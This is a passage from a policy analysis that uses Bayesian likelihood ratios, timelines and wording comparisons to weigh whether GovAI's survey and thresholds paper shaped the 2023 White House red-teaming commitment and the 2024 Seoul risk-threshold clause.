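He did credit outsiders with one provision, calling transparency reports, which describe a model's abilities and limits, "a big idea that came out of civil society". This was unprompted, since the interviewer had asked how the government was working with the companies and hadn't mentioned research groups. Moments earlier, he had described the red-teaming pledge without crediting anyone. If he remembered that research had shaped both provisions, he might have mentioned it both times. But he was summarizing months of work in a few sentences,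 so his silence about research on red-teaming counts only slightly against the survey.

Buchanan's background also supports a rival explanation. As a professor at Georgetown University, he had studied how cybersecurity, AI and statecraft intersect, so he would have known about red-teaming without GovAI.

### Comparing the wording

The first provision begins with a promise of "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The longest run of words it shares with GovAI's statement is "external red", which almost any text on the subject might contain. GovAI's statement also does not mention internal teams. Negotiation could have removed a longer match, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against GovAI's influence.

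The list of dangers in the provision tells us more. The companies promised to pay attention to five areas:

1. biological, chemical and radiological risks
2. cyber capabilities
3. the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems
4. a model's capacity to copy itself
5. societal risks such as bias

The system card for GPT-4 covers all five. GovAI's statement on dangerous capabilities gives misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as examples, but only misuse appears in the provision.

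Some of these matches are weaker than they look. Collins said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that AI risks involving biology and cyberattacks fitted existing national security priorities "pretty well", so officials could have listed both without reading a system card. Self-copying is a more unusual item, and a security official is unlikely to have added it without having met the idea in AI safety research. The idea could have come from the system card or from another source. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", the May 2023 paper with GovAI co-authors, lists "self-proliferation" as a dangerous capability.

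Later versions show how signatories can change a text. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* has the same red-teaming sentence as the White House version, so there is no sign that the companies published competing drafts. But the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version for the second group of companies, adds that red-teaming must be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". That phrase probably came from company lawyers. The main promise stayed the same, so the negotiators apparently regarded it as settled.

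### The numbers for red-teaming

The claim is that the survey contributed to the provision's coverage of outsiders. The first calculation starts from a prior of 0.25, which is generous because many other sources also recommended the practice. This prior already accounts for the match between the survey and the provision, so the table omits it. The last column repeats the calculation with numbers less favourable to GovAI.

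| Evidence (author's judgements) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff had seen the survey before the text was final | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06 |
| Three companies already used red teams, and the White House had announced a public exercise | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44 |
| The provision follows the subjects of GPT-4's system card and has no distinctive wording from the survey | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42 |
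| Buchanan credits outsiders with another provision, but not this one | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74 |
| GovAI reports sharing the results in the EU and UK, and claims no part in the commitments | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.30 ÷ 0.95 = 0.32 |
| All five, if independent | 0.137 | 0.465 | 0.29 | 0.046 |

With a prior of 0.25, confidence falls to 0.09. With a prior of 0.10 and the less favourable ratios, it falls to 0.005. Even with a prior of 0.5 and the first set of ratios, it falls to 0.23.

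The five items probably aren't independent. If the survey influenced the text through company staff, Buchanan might never have heard of it, GovAI might not have known, and little of the survey's wording would have survived. If this were the only possible route, and the sensitivities in the last three rows rose to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, the combined ratio would be 0.71 and a prior of 0.25 would fall only to 0.19. The evidence therefore counts least against indirect influence through the companies, mainly because that route would leave so few public traces.

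Separating existence, timing and wording gives clearer answers:

- **Existence.** There is almost no support for the claim that the provision would have left out outsiders without the survey. Even if the survey contributed, company practice and the May exercise would probably have been enough. If the chance that it was necessary, given that it contributed, is one in ten, the overall probability is about 0.01.
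- **Timing.** The evidence is against the survey, since the White House had asked for commitments before GovAI had any results to publish.
- **Wording.** Nothing in the provision points to the survey in particular, and the list of dangers points elsewhere.

What remains possible is that the survey made someone more comfortable with a pledge that was already likely.

### Where the thresholds came from

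The Seoul clause is a harder case because several documents proposed something close to it in the year before the summit. According to AGORA's copy, companies must set thresholds, check how close their models are to them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. A note allows companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, or other factors.

| Date | What happened |
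|---|---|
| May 2023 | GovAI's survey includes a statement about pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, then called ARC Evals, publishes its proposal for such policies |
| 27 October 2023 | The UK government publishes "Emerging processes" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
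| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies make the Seoul commitments |
| June 2024 | GovAI publishes "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" |

METR, a research non-profit that began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under its proposal, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and stops scaling up or deploying a model that exceeds those capabilities until the protections improve. The Seoul clauses have the same structure, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds.

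Anthropic published a week before METR, but that doesn't show who had the idea, because the two had worked together on Anthropic's policy. In May 2023, Schuett and colleagues had reported that the Alignment Research Center was developing a standard for dangerous capability evaluations aimed at "leading AI companies". An assessor who relied on the September dates would miss at least four months of earlier work.

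GovAI was also interested in the subject early. The pausing statement in its survey had an average rating of 1.6. When it asked participants at the May workshop what research was still needed, one suggestion was how to define thresholds and adjust them over time. But that suggestion raised the problem without proposing the answer that companies gave at Seoul.

Buchanan's account supports attributing influence to METR and the companies. He told the Washington AI Network that governments had built on the first summit "in more concrete ways in Seoul", and gave as his example "responsible scaling policies", a name both METR and Anthropic had used. But Buchanan was an American official describing a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, and by June 2024 the phrase may have been a general label for any such policy.

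The British account is less specific, because Ilott and Leung don't say who drafted the commitments. About six months after the summit, they were still working with industry and academics "to flesh out specific thresholds". Researchers who had no part in the clause could therefore have influenced how companies and governments later applied it.

### GovAI's paper and its earlier drafts

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) quotes the Seoul commitments in its introduction, so the published paper came after them and can't have caused the clause, though an earlier draft could have. The acknowledgements list 35 people who gave input, including Rohin Shah and Sébastien Krier, who both worked at Google DeepMind when they answered the 2023 survey. The acknowledgements aren't dated, so these people may have read a draft in March, before the commitments, or in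 June, after them.

The Seoul note and the paper by Koessler and colleagues have one notable similarity: both treat model capabilities and estimates of risk as separate ways to define a threshold. In the paper, capability thresholds limit what a model may be able to do, while risk thresholds limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. Aviation has a risk threshold of this kind. Under American guidance, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

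The two documents differ in other respects. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. The Seoul note lists both types as options. Koessler and colleagues would also prefer regulators to set the limits, whereas the Seoul clause leaves this to companies, with input from governments "as appropriate".

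The distinction also has older sources. Koessler and colleagues point out that "Emerging processes" had already recommended risk thresholds, though with little detail, and that NIST's framework recommends setting "risk tolerances". The word "intolerable" has an obvious source outside AI in a 1992 report on the tolerability of nuclear risk by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. GovAI and the British drafters could both have borrowed from ordinary safety regulation.

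GovAI had access to the government that co-hosted the Seoul summit. It seconded people to the technology department and, in 2024, to the AI Safety Institute, and it attended the summit itself. But it claims only to have advised companies after the summit.

### The numbers for thresholds

The table shows tests of three separate claims of contribution, which can all be true. For instance, METR's proposal might have influenced the British paper, which might then have influenced the Seoul text.

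| Candidate and evidence (author's judgements) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK paper:** it recommended thresholds almost seven months before Seoul | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8 |
| **UK paper:** the government that wrote it co-hosted the summit | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 |
| **METR:** three companies had published similar policies before Seoul | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.85 ÷ 0.65 = 1.3 |
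| **METR:** Buchanan linked Seoul to responsible scaling policies | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 1.25 |
| **GovAI:** its paper came out only after Seoul | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 0.24 |
| **GovAI:** the Seoul note separates capabilities from estimates of risk | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.7 | 0.50 ÷ 0.45 = 1.1 |
| **GovAI:** it had staff inside the British government | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2 |
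| **GovAI:** it claims only to have advised companies afterwards | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.35 ÷ 0.95 = 0.37 |

Each candidate starts with the same prior, 0.2 in the first calculation and 0.1 in the second.

| Candidate | Combined ratio | Confidence, from 0.2 | Less favourable ratio | Confidence, from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper | 7.5 | 0.65 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| METR's proposal | 4.3 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
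| GovAI's work | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Both calculations give the same ranking, but the UK paper goes from a probable influence to an improbable one. An assessor could defend the ranking but shouldn't report "65%" as a finding. The figure for METR is especially uncertain because Anthropic might have developed its policy without METR's help, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have followed Anthropic. That is why the false-positive rate for the three company policies is as high as 0.50.

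Confidence that GovAI's work contributed would rise considerably if the Seoul drafters' files contained a copy of its draft that predated the clause. If the drafters would have such a copy in 90% of cases where GovAI's work had contributed and in 15% of cases where it had not, the likelihood ratio would be 6. The late publication date would no longer matter, so its row would drop out of the calculation, and confidence would rise to 0.68 with the first set of numbers or 0.25 with the second. Evidence that the draft had reached only researchers outside government would count for much less.

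The clause would very probably have existed without GovAI's paper, since the UK paper and three companies' policies already contained the main idea. The date of the summit determined its timing. GovAI's strongest claim to influence is over the wording of the note that lets companies use estimates of risk. A British official who had read a draft of GovAI's paper might have added that option, but so could an official who knew only "Emerging processes".

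### One organization or a whole field

The case for influence on both provisions is much stronger for AI safety research as a whole than for GovAI. For red-teaming, the best evidence is the item about models copying themselves. Suppose a list of dangers would include that item in 40% of cases where AI safety research had influenced the drafters, and in 2% of cases where it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 20, which would raise confidence in the field's influence on the wording from 0.5 to 0.95. The idea may have reached the White House through OpenAI's staff, but they had asked an outside research group to test for it.

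This evidence doesn't show that AI safety research is the reason the provision exists. Red-teaming is older than the field, and officials with a security background could have asked for it anyway. The field seems to have influenced what red teams should look for more than whether companies should have them.

The groups that may have influenced the threshold clause (METR, GovAI and the safety researchers at Anthropic) all belong to the same field. If the first calculation's results for METR and GovAI were independent, the probability that at least one of them contributed would be 1 − 0.48 × 0.86, or 0.59. This figure excludes the Anthropic researchers, who also have a good claim to have contributed. It is reasonable to conclude that this community of researchers probably helped to produce the clause, although no single group can show that it did.

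Other institutes could build a case much like GovAI's. On the day of the White House announcement, Baker (2023) wrote in *Making AI (more) Safe, Secure, and Transparent* that research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, "provides important context" to the discussion. This isn't a claim of influence, but if CSET made one, it could show closer access than GovAI. According to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript of a public event, Buchanan was a senior fellow at CSET before he joined the government. An assessor working for CSET could therefore start with better evidence of access and still have nothing to connect CSET's research with the red-teaming provision.

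### The records that would change the results most

A few records could outweigh all the evidence in the tables. The figures below start from the more favourable results, 0.09 for the survey and 0.14 for GovAI's work on thresholds.

| Record | What it might show | GovAI's probability of contributing |
|---|---|---|
| White House drafts, May to July 2023 | Outsiders missing from a mid-May draft, then added in June | 0.09 → 0.25 |
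| A comment on those drafts | A drafter citing the survey as the reason for the change | 0.09 → 0.91 |
| The Seoul drafters' files | A GovAI draft on risk thresholds that predates the clause | 0.14 → 0.68 |
| Records of GovAI's secondments | A secondee working on the clause itself | 0.14 → 0.69 |

The first row uses an assumed likelihood ratio of 3.3, because companies or officials could also have widened the pledge in June. The comment in the second row would have a ratio of 100, but with the less favourable numbers it would still raise confidence only to 0.34, which wouldn't convince a determined sceptic. The last row uses an assumed ratio of 20 and leaves out the general evidence of access, because a secondee's direct involvement would replace it.

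Evidence about drafts could also rule out a publication as the source of a provision. If a White House draft from before 26 April 2023 already covered outside red teams, the idea could not have come from the survey, because GovAI had not yet sent it out. For Seoul, proof that no draft of the thresholds paper left GovAI before 21 May would rule out the paper, but not advice from a secondee or a private memo.

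For the indirect route, the most important missing evidence is company records. An assessor would want the internal messages in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic decided what to offer the White House, and any others that mentioned the survey. For Seoul, GovAI's version history of the thresholds paper, along with the e-mails used to send out each draft, would show who had the paper before the summit.
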